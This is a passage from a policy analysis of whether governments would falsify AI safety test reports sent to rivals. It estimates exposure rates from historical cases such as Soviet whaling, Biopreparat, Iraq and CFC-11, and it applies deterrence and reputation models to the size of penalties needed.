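The missing records were only weak evidence too. Suppose an analyst thought such gaps were 90% likely if Iraq was hiding weapons and 80% likely if it had destroyed them secretly and carelessly. The gaps should then have raised the analyst's estimate that Iraq was hiding weapons from 60% to about 63%. Similarly, missing AI test logs suggest concealment if an honest developer would normally have kept them, but only very weakly if developers in that country routinely delete them.

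### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that damages the ozone layer and was once common in insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their countries' production of such substances each year, and new production of CFC-11 was supposed to have ended worldwide by 2010. Emissions rose again from 2013, but no government had reported any new production that could explain the increase.

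In 2018, scientists announced that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than it should have been. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the source to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and weather models to work out where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces, as the researchers explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

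The measurements could not identify the industry responsible, but earlier reports by journalists and an environmental group had pointed to foam manufacturers, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Two stations also happened to be downwind, which helped. An article from The Conversation (2019) points out that the global monitoring network has gaps, so a similar source elsewhere might have gone unnoticed for longer.

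This case ended better than the others. The Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories, and by 2019, only a year after the first announcement, emissions from the region had returned to their pre-2013 level, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021).

However, China's reports may not have been lies. Nobody has shown that the officials who filed them knew about the illegal factories, and if they didn't, the reports were wrong but not false in the sense used here. The case is still useful for estimating how long a wrong report can last.

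### From delays to yearly rates

If a lie comes out after T years, the simplest estimate of its exposure rate is 1/T. Each delay in the table runs from the first false or wrong report to the time when the recipients had strong evidence against it. For the Soviet weapons, the delay starts when the convention began.

| Case | What the state reported | Who knew | What exposed it | Delay | Rate per year |
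|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | To the convention's members: no weapons programme | 1,000 to 2,000 experts, and part of a staff of 50,000 | A defector | 14.6 years | 7% |
| Soviet whaling | To the IWC's statistics bureau: false catches | Perhaps 5,000 at a time | An official, after the state had collapsed | 45 years | 2% |
| Iraq, 1991–95 | To UN inspectors: no weapons, then ten researchers | Probably a few hundred | Inspectors, then a defection | 4.2 years | 24% |
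| CFC-11 | To the Montreal Protocol's secretariat: no new production | Unknown, perhaps only the factories and their customers | Air measurements | 5 years | 20% |
| Iraq, 2002 | To the United Nations: no stocks | – | Nothing to expose, since the denial was true | – | – |

With λ = 1/T, the penalty needed to deter a lie with a one-off gain is 1 + rT times the gain. At a discount rate of r = 0.05, the penalty must be 1.2 times the gain for Iraq, 1.7 times for the Soviet weapons programme and about 3.3 times for whaling. At r = 0.3, the multiples are 2.3, 5.4 and 14.5.

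If all four cases had the same constant rate of exposure, the best estimate of that rate would be 4 exposures divided by the total of about 69 years in which exposure could have happened, or 5.8% a year. The plain average of the four rates is 13%, close to the 12% for the commercial AI model, but it is misleading because it gives five years of CFC-11 the same weight as 45 years of whaling.

Even that figure is very uncertain. A single delay of 14.6 years would fall within the middle 90% of possible outcomes if the true rate were anywhere between 0.35% and 20%. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Iraq's declaration of 4 August 1995 lasted only 13 days because its story was already being exposed, while a Soviet whaling report for 1966 lasted 27 years. To estimate how long a new lie would last, an analyst should measure from the first lie, since later ones may be exposed along with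 it.

### The lies that never came out

The bigger problem is that every lie in the table was exposed, so Hagen's objection to Grimes's estimates applies here too. For example, suppose many governments told lies 50 years ago, and each lie had an exposure rate of 1% a year. By now, about 39% of the lies would have come out, after an average of 23 years. An analyst who looked only at those would estimate the rate at 1/23, or 4.4% a year, which is more than four times too high. The analyst would then conclude that a penalty of about 2.1 times the gain would deter a state with r = 0.05, when the penalty would need to be 6 times the gain.

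The comparison would be better with a list of statements chosen before anyone knew whether they were true, such as every declaration under a particular treaty in a particular year. Adding more famous cases would not help, because the sample would still contain only exposed lies. Even with such a list, a declaration that nobody has contradicted could be true or a lie that is still hidden.

The estimate is sensitive to undiscovered lies. Adding one that has lasted 50 years gives 4 exposures in 119 years, which lowers the rate from 5.8% to 3.4% a year. If there is one such lie for each exposed one, the rate is 1.5%. We can't know which figure is closer to the truth, but any correction for undiscovered lies lowers the rate.

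### Exposure that took a collapse or a defeat

Counting the whaling case as an exposure also overstates the risk a Soviet minister faced. Clapham and Ivashchenko write that Yablokov's speech was possible only because the Soviet Union had dissolved. A minister in 1960 would have had little reason to care about this risk, because if the state fell he would have had much worse problems than a whaling scandal. For measuring deterrence, it makes more sense to count whaling as a lie that survived 43 years, until the Soviet Union ended in 1991. This leaves 3 exposures in 67 years, or 4.5% a year.

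Pasechnik's defection is different because the Soviet Union still existed when it happened. Western governments had the evidence two years before the collapse and could have imposed a penalty then. The collapse mattered for the admission in 1992, but those governments did not need to wait for the admission.

Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council could demand inspections under threat of continued sanctions. Neither the United States nor China would accept anything like this for its AI companies. Without Iraq, the estimate is 2 exposures in 63 years, or 3.2% per year.

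CFC-11 drifted across a border, where foreign scientists could measure it without anyone's permission. The factories could have prevented this only by stopping. Growth media also leave a trace, because somebody has to sell and ship them. A test result leaves no such trace, since testing version 4.1 uses the same electricity whether it succeeds twice or 12 times. The estimate for a model that never leaves a laboratory should therefore exclude CFC-11 too, which leaves 1 exposure in 58 years, or 1.7% a year.

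These figures depend on a handful of cases and on judgements about which to exclude, so 1.7% is only a rough estimate. But they suggest that the 3.5% for the military model was too high. At 1.7%, the required penalty rises from 2.4 to 3.9 times the gain for a state with r = 0.05, and from 9.6 to about 18 times for a state with r = 0.3. The 12% for the commercial model can be right only if accidents and outside testing add as much as the earlier table assumed, because people and intelligence services alone have rarely reached that rate.

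### How quiet large groups can be

The two Soviet cases also test the formula that turns a headcount into a rate. With Grimes's low value of p, about 4 in a million per person per year, a secret shared by 50,000 people should have an exposure rate of 18% a year. With his high value, the same secret should come out almost immediately. Biopreparat kept its secret for 14.6 years.

The likely explanation is that far fewer than 50,000 people knew enough. If only the 1,000 to 2,000 pathogen experts did, a rate of 7% a year and a headcount of 1,500 imply a p of about 46 in a million, which is between Grimes's two values. For whaling, a rate of 2.2% and 5,000 people imply about 4 in a million, almost the same as his PRISM figure. This agreement is only weak evidence, because the headcounts are guesses and both lies were eventually exposed. But it gives some reason to think that his high value, 245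 in a million, is too high for a state that controls its people tightly.

These values imply that the twenty people who know about the false grid result would expose it at a rate of between 0.01% and 0.1% a year. The earlier table used 0.5% for the military model. Correcting this hardly changes the total, because whistleblowers were only a small part of it, but an analyst should not expect much from them in a secretive state. The rate may well be higher in a democracy with a free press, since an engineer in California could call a journalist, while Pasechnik had to reach a foreign embassy.

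### The closest case to an AI test result

An AI test result that stays inside a laboratory most resembles the Soviet whaling figures. In both cases, staff keep detailed records of what happened because their own organisation needs them. A ministry then sends abroad a shorter version that looks better, and the recipient can't check it against the original records. An inspector employed by the same government is unlikely to help. The Soviet inspectors received production bonuses like everyone else on the ships.

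A false AI test result is easier to hide than false whaling figures in some ways and harder in others. Only about twenty people need to know about it, compared with thousands of whalers, and nobody has to keep them away from foreign ports. But the rules required staff to burn the paper whale passports after a few months, whereas an engineer can copy a complete set of test logs in seconds. It took someone as stubborn as Tormosov to save the whaling records, while AI logs may survive simply because nobody remembers to delete every copy.

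Falsification can also leave detectable patterns in the numbers. When officials recorded undersized whales as longer than they were, the reported catches showed a suspicious peak just above the legal minimum length, with fewer whales in the next size group. Ivashchenko and colleagues say that such oddities helped Mikhalev discover that the falsification continued after international observers came on board in 1972. One AI safety report contains far too little data for this kind of check. But if a state reported scores for fifty models and a surprising number were just below the danger threshold, the scores would deserve a closer look, although honest scores can cluster there too.

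If the company publishes the model's weights, the closest case is CFC-11 instead, because outsiders can test the model without the reporting state's permission, just as scientists could measure the gas in the atmosphere. Outsiders would also get an answer much faster, since the extra CFC-11 had to build up for years before anyone was sure of it.

If false reports about an unreleased model were exposed at the whaling rate of 2.2% a year, a false report would have only about a 6% chance of coming out within three years. At the rate for the Soviet biological weapons, the chance would be 19%. At either rate, version 4.1 would be obsolete by the time exposure became likely.

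## Estimating what exposure would cost the reporting state

At an exposure rate of 1.7% a year, a penalty would have to be at least 3.9 times the gain to deter a patient state (r = 0.05) from lying about the military model, and about 18 times the gain to deter an impatient one (r = 0.3). For the commercial model, at 12% a year, 1.4 times is enough for the patient state and 3.5 times for the impatient one. No treaty sets a fine for lying about AI tests, so an analyst has to estimate the penalty by adding up the separate losses that exposure could bring. As before, chip controls that the rival would have imposed after an honest report don't count.

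### Four kinds of loss

The most direct loss from exposure is credibility. A ministry caught reporting 2 successes instead of 12 will find it harder to get version 5 accepted, even if version 5 is safe. That loss matters a lot to a state that plans to send many more reports, but not to one that is about to leave the dialogue.

The rival can also retaliate, for example by sanctioning the company, or end the agreement under which the state sent the report. Ending an agreement usually hurts both sides. A government that closes the incident channel over a false test result loses the warnings it would have received.

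Other countries may react too, including those that buy the company's models. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, notes that legal scholars usually equate reputational damage with exclusion from future treaties, which may seem too minor to matter when national security is at stake. Blandford argues that a violation can do more damage by becoming a focal point, an event that leads other states to agree that the violator is a threat.

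*International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2024) notes that evidence on how outsiders react is scarce. One survey experiment asked 1,515 American adults about broken commitments to peace in relations between China and Japan. Breaking a commitment damaged a country's reputation, especially if the country was a rival. But respondents still wanted to cooperate on issues of mutual concern with a country they distrusted on other issues. AI accidents are an issue of mutual concern, so third parties may keep working with a government that lied about them.

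Exposure may also hurt the responsible leaders at home. *Limited Spin* (Maxey 2021) found in three survey experiments that American presidents suffer politically for misinforming the public about military action, even when the operation succeeds. Partisanship affects who punishes whom. *Who Punishes Leaders for Lying About the Use of Force* (2023) found that people who consider lying socially acceptable are less willing to punish a leader for it. But both studies concern lies to the leader's own public. Voters might forgive or even approve of a lie told to a rival, so this part of the penalty is probably small unless the ministry also published the false result at home.

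### Whether states have reputations for honesty

Scholars of international relations have debated for decades whether a state's past behaviour affects how others treat it later. If it doesn't, a state caught lying in a safety report would lose little credibility.

*The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002) models diplomacy as cheap talk in a game that states play repeatedly. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate in the near future and is less likely to get what it wants, which gives states a reason to be honest. In the model in *Honest Threats* (Guisinger and Smith 2002), others believe a country or leader only while its record is clean, so leaders keep their word in order to be believed in later crises. Both models show why a lie would harm the state that told it if other states kept track of lies, but neither shows that states do keep track.

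Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and international politics*, studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. Mercer argues that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute it to the circumstances and don't expect the same thing next time. When an adversary stands firm, which they dislike, they attribute it to the adversary's character. Press (2005) studied the European crises of the 1930s and the Cold War, and also found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policy-makers predicted what an opponent would do from its record of backing down. They looked at its power and interests instead.

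Mercer and Press were writing about resolve, the willingness to risk war, and Mercer's psychology may support the opposite conclusion about lies. Being lied to is unwelcome, so a government would presumably blame the liar's character and remember the lie. It might attribute an honest report to circumstances, because the report is welcome. If so, a state can easily get a reputation for lying but will struggle to get one for honesty, at least with a rival.

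Later statistical evidence favours the view that past behaviour matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) used a dataset of 2,332 militarised incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001. A country that had yielded without using force in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years, even after controlling for the number of disputes each country got into. They think sceptics missed this effect because they looked for it during crises, when leaders have already used the opponent's past behaviour to judge its interests and may not mention that behaviour again.

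The effect was strongest when the new dispute resembled the old one. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, while yielding over something else had a far smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Countries that had only watched the earlier dispute also reacted less than the country involved in it. This suggests that if a state's AI safety report is exposed as false, its rival will trust its next AI reports much less, but not necessarily what it says about trade.

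Applying findings about a reputation for resolve to a reputation for honesty is a guess. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books, describes progress towards a consensus that reputation matters, but criticizes researchers for concentrating on resolve and neglecting other kinds of reputation.

### Governments that know and keep quiet

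A rival that discovers the lie may say nothing, to avoid revealing how it found out. Carnegie and Carson call this a "disclosure dilemma" in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). A government with intelligence about a violation can often gain by revealing it, since other countries may then help punish the violator. But the violator may also work out how the government knew, and adapt. When Germany released drone photographs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders were able to go back and destroy mass graves. A government can leave out the sensitive details, but the accusation is then harder to believe. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), also by Carnegie and Carson, describes the same reluctance to share intelligence about nuclear violations.

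The choice between exposing a lie and protecting a source is especially hard when the lie concerns a secret test result. If only twenty people know that version 4.1 succeeded 12 times, a rival that publishes that number lets the ministry narrow its search for a spy to those twenty. Keeping the group small therefore makes the lie less likely to be discovered and makes a rival that does discover it more reluctant to speak. Foreign testers who retest published weights have no source to protect, so they can announce the result immediately.

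International organisations can reduce the problem by receiving intelligence in confidence, checking it and publishing only their conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set up procedures like this, and American intelligence then helped it to indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson's data suggest that almost half of international organisations have some kind of confidentiality process. The United States and China have no shared body that could do this for AI tests, and a new one would first have to convince both that it could keep secrets. Governments could also pass it evidence against rivals while withholding evidence against allies.

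If a rival secretly reads the logs and keeps quiet about the lie it finds, the reporting state still faces part of the penalty, because the rival will disbelieve its next report. But other countries and the reporting state's own voters learn nothing, and the rival will struggle to explain sanctions if it won't give the reason for them.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile shows how slowly a government can move from suspicion to punishment. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but allowed tests over those distances from a fixed launcher if the missile was intended for ships or aircraft. In November 2018, Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how Russia had used this exception (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's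 INF Treaty Violation*). Russia first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

| When | What the United States did | What Russia did |
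|---|---|---|
| Late 2000s | Noticed suspicious activity by 2008, according to press reports | Began flight tests |
| Late 2011 | Began to tell members of Congress | Continued testing |
| 2013 | Complained to Russia in private | Denied any violation |
| July 2014 | Accused Russia in public, without naming the missile or giving evidence | Denied it again |
| December 2016 | Kept pressing Russia to comply | Deployed the missile |
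| Late 2017 | Named the missile, and announced economic measures against its makers and research on an American equivalent | Admitted that the missile existed, but said its range was legal |
| October and November 2018 | Announced in October that it would leave the treaty | Called the accusations fabrications in November |
| August 2019 | Left the treaty | Still denied the violation |

According to Coats, Russia kept demanding more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. An innocent government would also want to see the evidence against it, but a guilty one could use that evidence to shut down the source. Russia acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its name, about four years after the first private complaint.

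Protecting sources probably explains only part of the delay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) suggests that American analysts may have disagreed about the missile's range, or that the early tests may have stayed within the limit. The Obama administration also wanted to keep the treaty and hoped to bring Russia back into compliance.

A state that expects such delays has less to fear. If the rival waits s years between finding the evidence and imposing the penalty, the expected penalty is multiplied by e^(−rs). Five years passed between the public accusation and the end of the treaty, and a wait that long leaves 78% of the penalty for a state with r = 0.05 but only 22% for one with r = 0.3.

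It is also unclear how much the end of the treaty hurt Russia. Coats thought Russia probably wanted to be free of it, and had meant to keep the United States bound by it while quietly building illegal missiles. By late 2018, Russia had fielded several battalions of them. In a statement collected by the Arms Control Association, Eliot Engel, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the American withdrawal opened the way for an arms race in which Russia could act with impunity. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that Russia has since added other intermediate-range weapons. But the American military has also been working on ground launchers for such missiles, which hurts Russia.

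An analyst should ask whether the reporting state still wants the agreement before counting the end of the agreement as a loss. A government that expects to pull ahead in AI might welcome an end to the dialogue, especially if the other side ends it.

### Leaders who leave before exposure

The officials who approve a false report may have left office by the time it is exposed. If they have a 20% chance of leaving each year and don't care what happens afterwards, the effect is the same as adding 0.2 to their discount rate. For leaders with r = 0.05, this raises the penalty needed to deter them from 1.4 to 3.1 times the gain for the commercial model, and from 3.9 to about 16 times for the military model.

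A change of leader might also restore the state's credibility. Guisinger and Smith compare the case where a country has a single reputation for honesty with the case where each leader has their own. In the second case, citizens have a reason to remove a leader caught bluffing, because others may believe the successor. Being caught therefore does more harm to the leader but less to the state. Iraq tried something similar in 1995 when it blamed its false declarations on Kamel, who had already fled.

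Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results suggest that a state can't easily escape its past by changing leaders. Yielding had about the same effect on later challenges whether or not the leader who yielded was still in power. But a change of leader on the other side can matter. In the missile dispute, Obama stayed in the treaty after accusing Russia of violating it, and Trump left.

### Errors and false alarms

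Even if someone publishes the logs of version 4.1, the ministry can call its figure an honest mistake, and the rival can't rule that out unless it can show what the officials knew.

The excuse works because it is plausible. Flatly denying something obvious may achieve less. *Denying the Obvious* describes an earlier survey experiment by Pischedda and Cheon on actions that are easy to trace to a state. It reports that people on the receiving end were about equally willing to escalate whether the state denied the action or admitted it.

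The rival also has to allow for false alarms, such as a forged leak or a retest with better tools. Suppose governments report on 1,000 models, of which 300 are dangerous, and the lying rate is 0.5. The 700 safe models receive true reports of "passed", and 150 of the dangerous ones receive false reports of "passed". If evidence of lying appears within a year against 10% of the false reports and 3% of the true ones, there will be 15 real alarms and 21 false ones. The share of alarms that concern lies is

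(0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.03) = 0.015/0.036, or about 42%.

The alarm is still useful, since only 18% of "passed" reports were false to begin with. But a government that imposed full sanctions after every alarm would punish more truthful reports than lies. Some states with safe models might then prefer not to report.

The next table shows how this share changes with the lying rate. A second, independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.1/0.03, or about 3.3.

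| Lying rate | Chance of a lie after one alarm | Chance of a lie after two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 32% |

When states lie less, an alarm is more likely to be false. So if the threat of punishment makes states more honest, it also makes each punishment harder to justify. The second column of percentages also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Two foreign teams that both used better tools than the ministry's testers could easily be wrong for the same reason, whereas a retest and an engineer's testimony are less likely to share a mistake.

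If the rival scales its response to the strength of the evidence and imposes 42% of the full penalty after one alarm, the full penalty has to be 2.4 times as large to deter as well. For the commercial model, the full penalty would need to be 3.4 times the gain for a state with r = 0.05 and 8.4 times the gain for one with r = 0.3.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the recipient respond to ambiguous findings in steps, first asking for clarification, then investigating more closely, and imposing a partial penalty if doubts remain. They argue that partial penalties would discourage a state from many small, ambiguous violations. Asking first also makes sense because a ministry that told the truth can usually explain itself more easily than one that lied. But this works only if the accused state cooperates. The INF Treaty's commission for such questions met about the Russian missile in 2016 and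 2017 but resolved nothing.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who gets unreliable evidence about which of several possible attackers is responsible and wants to punish only the guilty one. In this model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but pursuing too much certainty can weaken it. The defender also does better if it can commit to a response in advance, though committing to retaliate more after every signal is not always best. A recipient of AI reports could announce, for example, that it will ask questions after one alarm and impose sanctions after two independent ones.

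### Adding up the penalty

The four losses depend on different events after the evidence arrives, so an analyst should estimate them separately. The figures below are invented and use the gain from lying as the unit.

| Loss | Full size | What has to happen | Chance | Expected size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in later reports | 1 | The rival is convinced that the state lied | 70% | 0.7 |
| Retaliation or the end of an agreement | 2 | The rival is also willing to act | 25% | 0.5 |
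| Damage with third parties | 1 | The rival publishes convincing evidence | 25% | 0.25 |
| Trouble at home | 0.5 | The evidence is public and the leaders are still in office | 10% | 0.05 |
| Total | 4.5 | | | 1.5 |

A penalty of 4.5 times the gain would deter both the patient and the impatient state from lying about the commercial model, but only the patient state from lying about the military model. The expected penalty is 1.5 times the gain, which is barely enough to deter the patient state from lying about the commercial model and would not deter the other lies. If the rival were half as likely to retaliate, the expected penalty would fall to 1.25 times the gain, and even the patient state would gain by lying about the commercial model.

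The rival's loss of belief in the reporting state makes up less than a quarter of the full penalty for exposure. It makes up almost half of the expected penalty, which weights each part by how likely it is to be imposed, because the rival can stop believing the state without accusing it in public or giving up anything of its own.

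## Allowing for reputation when a state reports repeatedly

The table of losses used an invented figure for the state's loss from the rival's disbelief, setting it equal to the gain from lying. The real loss depends on how much the rival's belief would have been worth to the state in later years. If one year of belief is worth v, and the rival never believes the state again after discovering a lie, the state loses v in every later year, for a discounted total of v/r. This total is 20v for a state with r = 0.05, but only 3.3v for one with r = 0.3.

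Putting L = v/r into the condition for a single report with a one-off gain gives

B ≤ [λ/(λ + r)] × v/r.

The table shows the largest gain from lying that this penalty can outweigh, measured in years of belief. The rates of 0.017 and 0.12 are the earlier estimates for the military and the commercial model.

| Exposure rate per year | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
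| 0.1 | 13.3 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 0.12 | 14.1 | 5.5 | 0.95 |

Impatience weakens the deterrent effect of lost belief more than that of a fixed penalty, because r discounts both the wait until exposure and the years of disbelief that would follow. At λ = 0.1, raising r from 0.1 to 0.3 halves the deterrent effect of a fixed penalty but cuts that of lost belief to a sixth.

Counting reports gives a rough estimate of v. Suppose a ministry reports on five models a year, three of which are safe, and the rival rejects any model without a report it believes. If each acceptance is worth B, honest reporting brings the ministry 3B a year, so v = 3B. The prospect of no longer being believed then deters a lie in every cell of the table except the one for the military model at r = 0.3. If the ministry sends only one report every two years, v falls to 0.3B, and that prospect no longer deters the state with r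 = 0.3 in any row.

Being believed is also worth more to a state that often has safe models to report. If only one model in twenty is safe, a ministry that sends five reports a year will have a safe one to report about once every four years. So reputation, like early detection, does least to deter false reports from the states with the worst results. It also works only if the rival remembers earlier reports. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) supports the view that states remember past behaviour in disputes.

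### Telling the truth until a lie is worth it

A state can also build a reputation for accurate reporting so that it can exploit it later with a false report. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. A friendly adviser always tells the truth. Because advisers can show they are reliable only through their behaviour, a hostile one sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

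Under the condition above, with λ = 0.1 and r = 0.1, a hostile ministry reports truthfully on every model for which a lie would gain it less than five years of belief. When it then has a model for which a lie would gain it eight years, it lies. The rival cannot predict this lie from the ministry's record, because a friendly ministry would have sent the same reports up to that point. An analyst should therefore compare the stakes of a new report with those of the earlier ones, since ten honest reports about office assistants are weak evidence that a report about a model built for cyber operations is honest.

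The rival can raise the stakes gradually, for example by relying on the first reports only for minor decisions. An impatient liar will then reveal itself while the harm is small, but a patient one will wait until the stakes are higher.

Even an unbroken record of true reports may not show that a state is honest. Suppose 60% of models are safe, and the rival thinks the ministry is equally likely to be honest or to report "passed" whatever the results. An honest ministry would report "passed" 60% of the time and a dishonest one always would, so a "passed" report lowers the rival's belief that the ministry is honest from 50% to 37.5%. If a retest then confirms that the model is safe, that belief returns to 50%, because a dishonest ministry would also have reported "passed" for a safe model. Even after ten such confirmed reports, it would still be 50%.

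A report of bad results is much better evidence of honesty, since this liar would never send one. A cleverer liar would send one if the admission did it little harm, so only admissions that delayed a valuable launch should count.

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, found the same pattern in a two-period model where a decision-maker suspects an adviser of bias. Any message that favours the suspected bias lowers the adviser's reputation, even if it turns out to be correct. Morris focuses on the honest adviser, who may report the opposite of what the evidence shows in order to keep being heard. If the adviser cares enough about later decisions, the messages convey no information. A well-meaning safety institute could similarly exaggerate small failures to avoid looking like its government's mouthpiece. A government with a launch at stake has less reason to do so, but it might still include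 some harmless failures in a report to make the rest more believable.

### Why patience does not guarantee honesty

The condition assumes that the audience never believes a state again after one exposed lie, so it implies that a patient enough state never lies. Recent work on repeated cheap talk shows what can happen when the audience expects some lying and forgives part of it.

Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, studied an institution that makes regular announcements, such as a health agency that warns of infections. The agency may follow a fixed rule that includes a limited amount of lying, or it may be strategic and want the public to take precautions whether or not the risk is high. The public doesn't know which. In the equilibrium that is best for a strategic agency, it always lies when its reputation is very high, and the public still believes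 it. When its reputation is lower, it mixes truth and lies, and in nearly all the computed examples it tells the truth more often when its reputation is worse.

A rival may believe a ministry that lies whenever it suits it, because the rival thinks the ministry is probably honest. Suppose a third of AI models are safe and the rival is 80% sure that the ministry is honest. If a dishonest ministry reports every dangerous model as "passed", a "passed" report is still right 71% of the time. A rival that accepts any model more likely to be safe than not will therefore accept this one. Mathevet and colleagues mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal evidence that firms misbehave when they are most popular.

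Their results also make Min and Ederer's analysis of lie detection more relevant to governments, even though it assumed a sender that could commit itself to a lying rate. A very patient sender with a reputation to protect does almost as well as one that can commit, provided the audience thinks it might be following a rule close to the ideal one. A patient state may therefore lie as much as its rival will tolerate. In the example where a third of models are safe, it could lie about almost half of the dangerous ones.

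*Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei 2020) replaces the fixed rule with senders who dislike lying to different degrees. Each new audience can compare the sender's past reports with what turned out to be true. Pei constructs equilibria in which the sender exploits its reputation and then rebuilds it by telling the truth more often. If a state starts reporting accurately after a scandal, an analyst can't tell from the reports alone whether it has reformed or is preparing to lie again.

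In all of these models the truth comes out soon after each report. That roughly fits an AI model with published weights, which foreign testers can examine within weeks. A lie about an unreleased military model, with an exposure rate of 1.7% a year, has about a 95% chance of going unexposed for three years, so by then the rival would know little more about the ministry's honesty than it did at the start.

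### When a wrong report could be an honest mistake

In Sobel's model the sender knows the truth, so a wrong report proves a lie. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to senders whose private information is unreliable, such as market insiders and investment gurus. An honest guru is sometimes wrong, so an opportunist can pass off a lie as an honest mistake. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

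AI safety tests fit this assumption well. Suppose 60% of models are safe and honest testers miss one dangerous model in ten. An honest ministry then wrongly reports "passed" for 4% of all models. If a dishonest ministry also reports "passed" for half of the dangerous models it detects, its figure is 22%. A false "passed" is 5.5 times as likely from a dishonest ministry as from an honest one. After seeing one, a rival that was 80% sure of the ministry's honesty should be 42% sure.

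The dishonest ministry can repair the damage by reporting that some models failed. It reports "failed" for 18% of models and the honest one for 36%, so each "failed" report doubles the odds that the ministry is honest. Three such reports raise the rival's confidence in the ministry's honesty to 85%, slightly above where it started. If the testers never made mistakes, the same wrong report would have proved that the ministry had lied, and no later "failed" report could have helped.

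Stocken (2000) is more optimistic in *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure*. In the model, a manager has private information about a firm and reports to an investor, who can't verify the report. The manager communicates nothing if they meet only once, but almost always tells the truth if they meet repeatedly, provided the manager is patient enough, a later accounting report is useful enough for judging what the manager said, and the investor judges the manager's record over a long enough period.

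A long period helps because it averages out honest mistakes. Suppose the rival in the last example eventually learns the truth about every model, and stops believing a ministry that wrongly reports "passed" four or more times in 25 reports. An honest ministry has less than a 2% chance of losing the rival's trust this way, while one that lies about half of its bad results has an 83% chance. If the rival judged by a single report, it would condemn the honest ministry 4% of the time and catch the dishonest one only 22% of the time.

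State AI reports only partly meet Stocken's conditions. At five reports a year, 25 reports would take five years, a long time for an AI dialogue that had barely begun in 2026. The condition that a later report be useful for checking earlier ones is even harder to meet. A firm has to publish accounts on a fixed date even if they embarrass the manager, but no government has to publish a test log. Foreign retests can provide a check on released models, but nothing does so for models that stay inside a laboratory. A ministry could therefore be honest about released models, which its rival can check, and lie about unreleased ones, so the rival should keep a separate record for each kind.

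Benabou and Laroque conclude that when truthfulness is hard to verify, it may be necessary to restrict insiders' trading. Such a restriction reduces what insiders can gain by misleading people. The equivalent for AI would be to make less depend on the report, for example by accepting a launch only for a limited number of users at first. A smaller B makes the lie easier to deter even if the rival cannot change λ or r.

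### Later lies cost less

A state that is already hiding one lie has less to lose from another. If the first lie is exposed, the rival's belief is gone, and the second lie makes no difference to that. With one hidden lie, the expected value of the rival's belief falls from v/r to v/(λ + r), because it may end at any time. If each further lie adds its own exposure rate λ, the cost of lie number k is

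v/(r + (k − 1)λ) − v/(r + kλ).

With λ = 0.1, the costs in years of belief are:

| | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lie | 13.3 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Second lie | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Third lie | 1.1 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The drop is steepest for a patient state, which risks decades of being believed with its first lie but only a fifth as much with its second. After the first lie, it may therefore lie about matters that would never have tempted it before.

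This also means that checking the condition for one lie at a time can mislead an analyst. Suppose λ and r are both 0.1 and the state has three models with bad results, each of which would gain it three years of belief if the rival accepted a false report. One lie isn't worthwhile, because the state would gain three years and lose five. With two lies it would gain six years and lose 6.7. But with three it would gain nine years and lose only 7.5, so the state does best to lie about all three. The analyst should compare complete honesty with lying about everything, as well as with a single lie.

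A state has even less reason to avoid the extra lies if they involve the same people and files, because they then add little to the risk of exposure. The Soviet ministry that falsified whale catches was in this position for decades, and by 1965 it probably saw little new risk in another season of false figures.

The rival could counter this by letting a state withdraw a false report for a modest penalty. In the example with λ and r at 0.1, a state with one hidden lie would give up as much as five years of being believed for a clean record. But a state planning to lie would also count on being able to withdraw its report, so the penalty has to exceed what the state gained from the lie before correcting it.

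### Whether the rival would really stop listening

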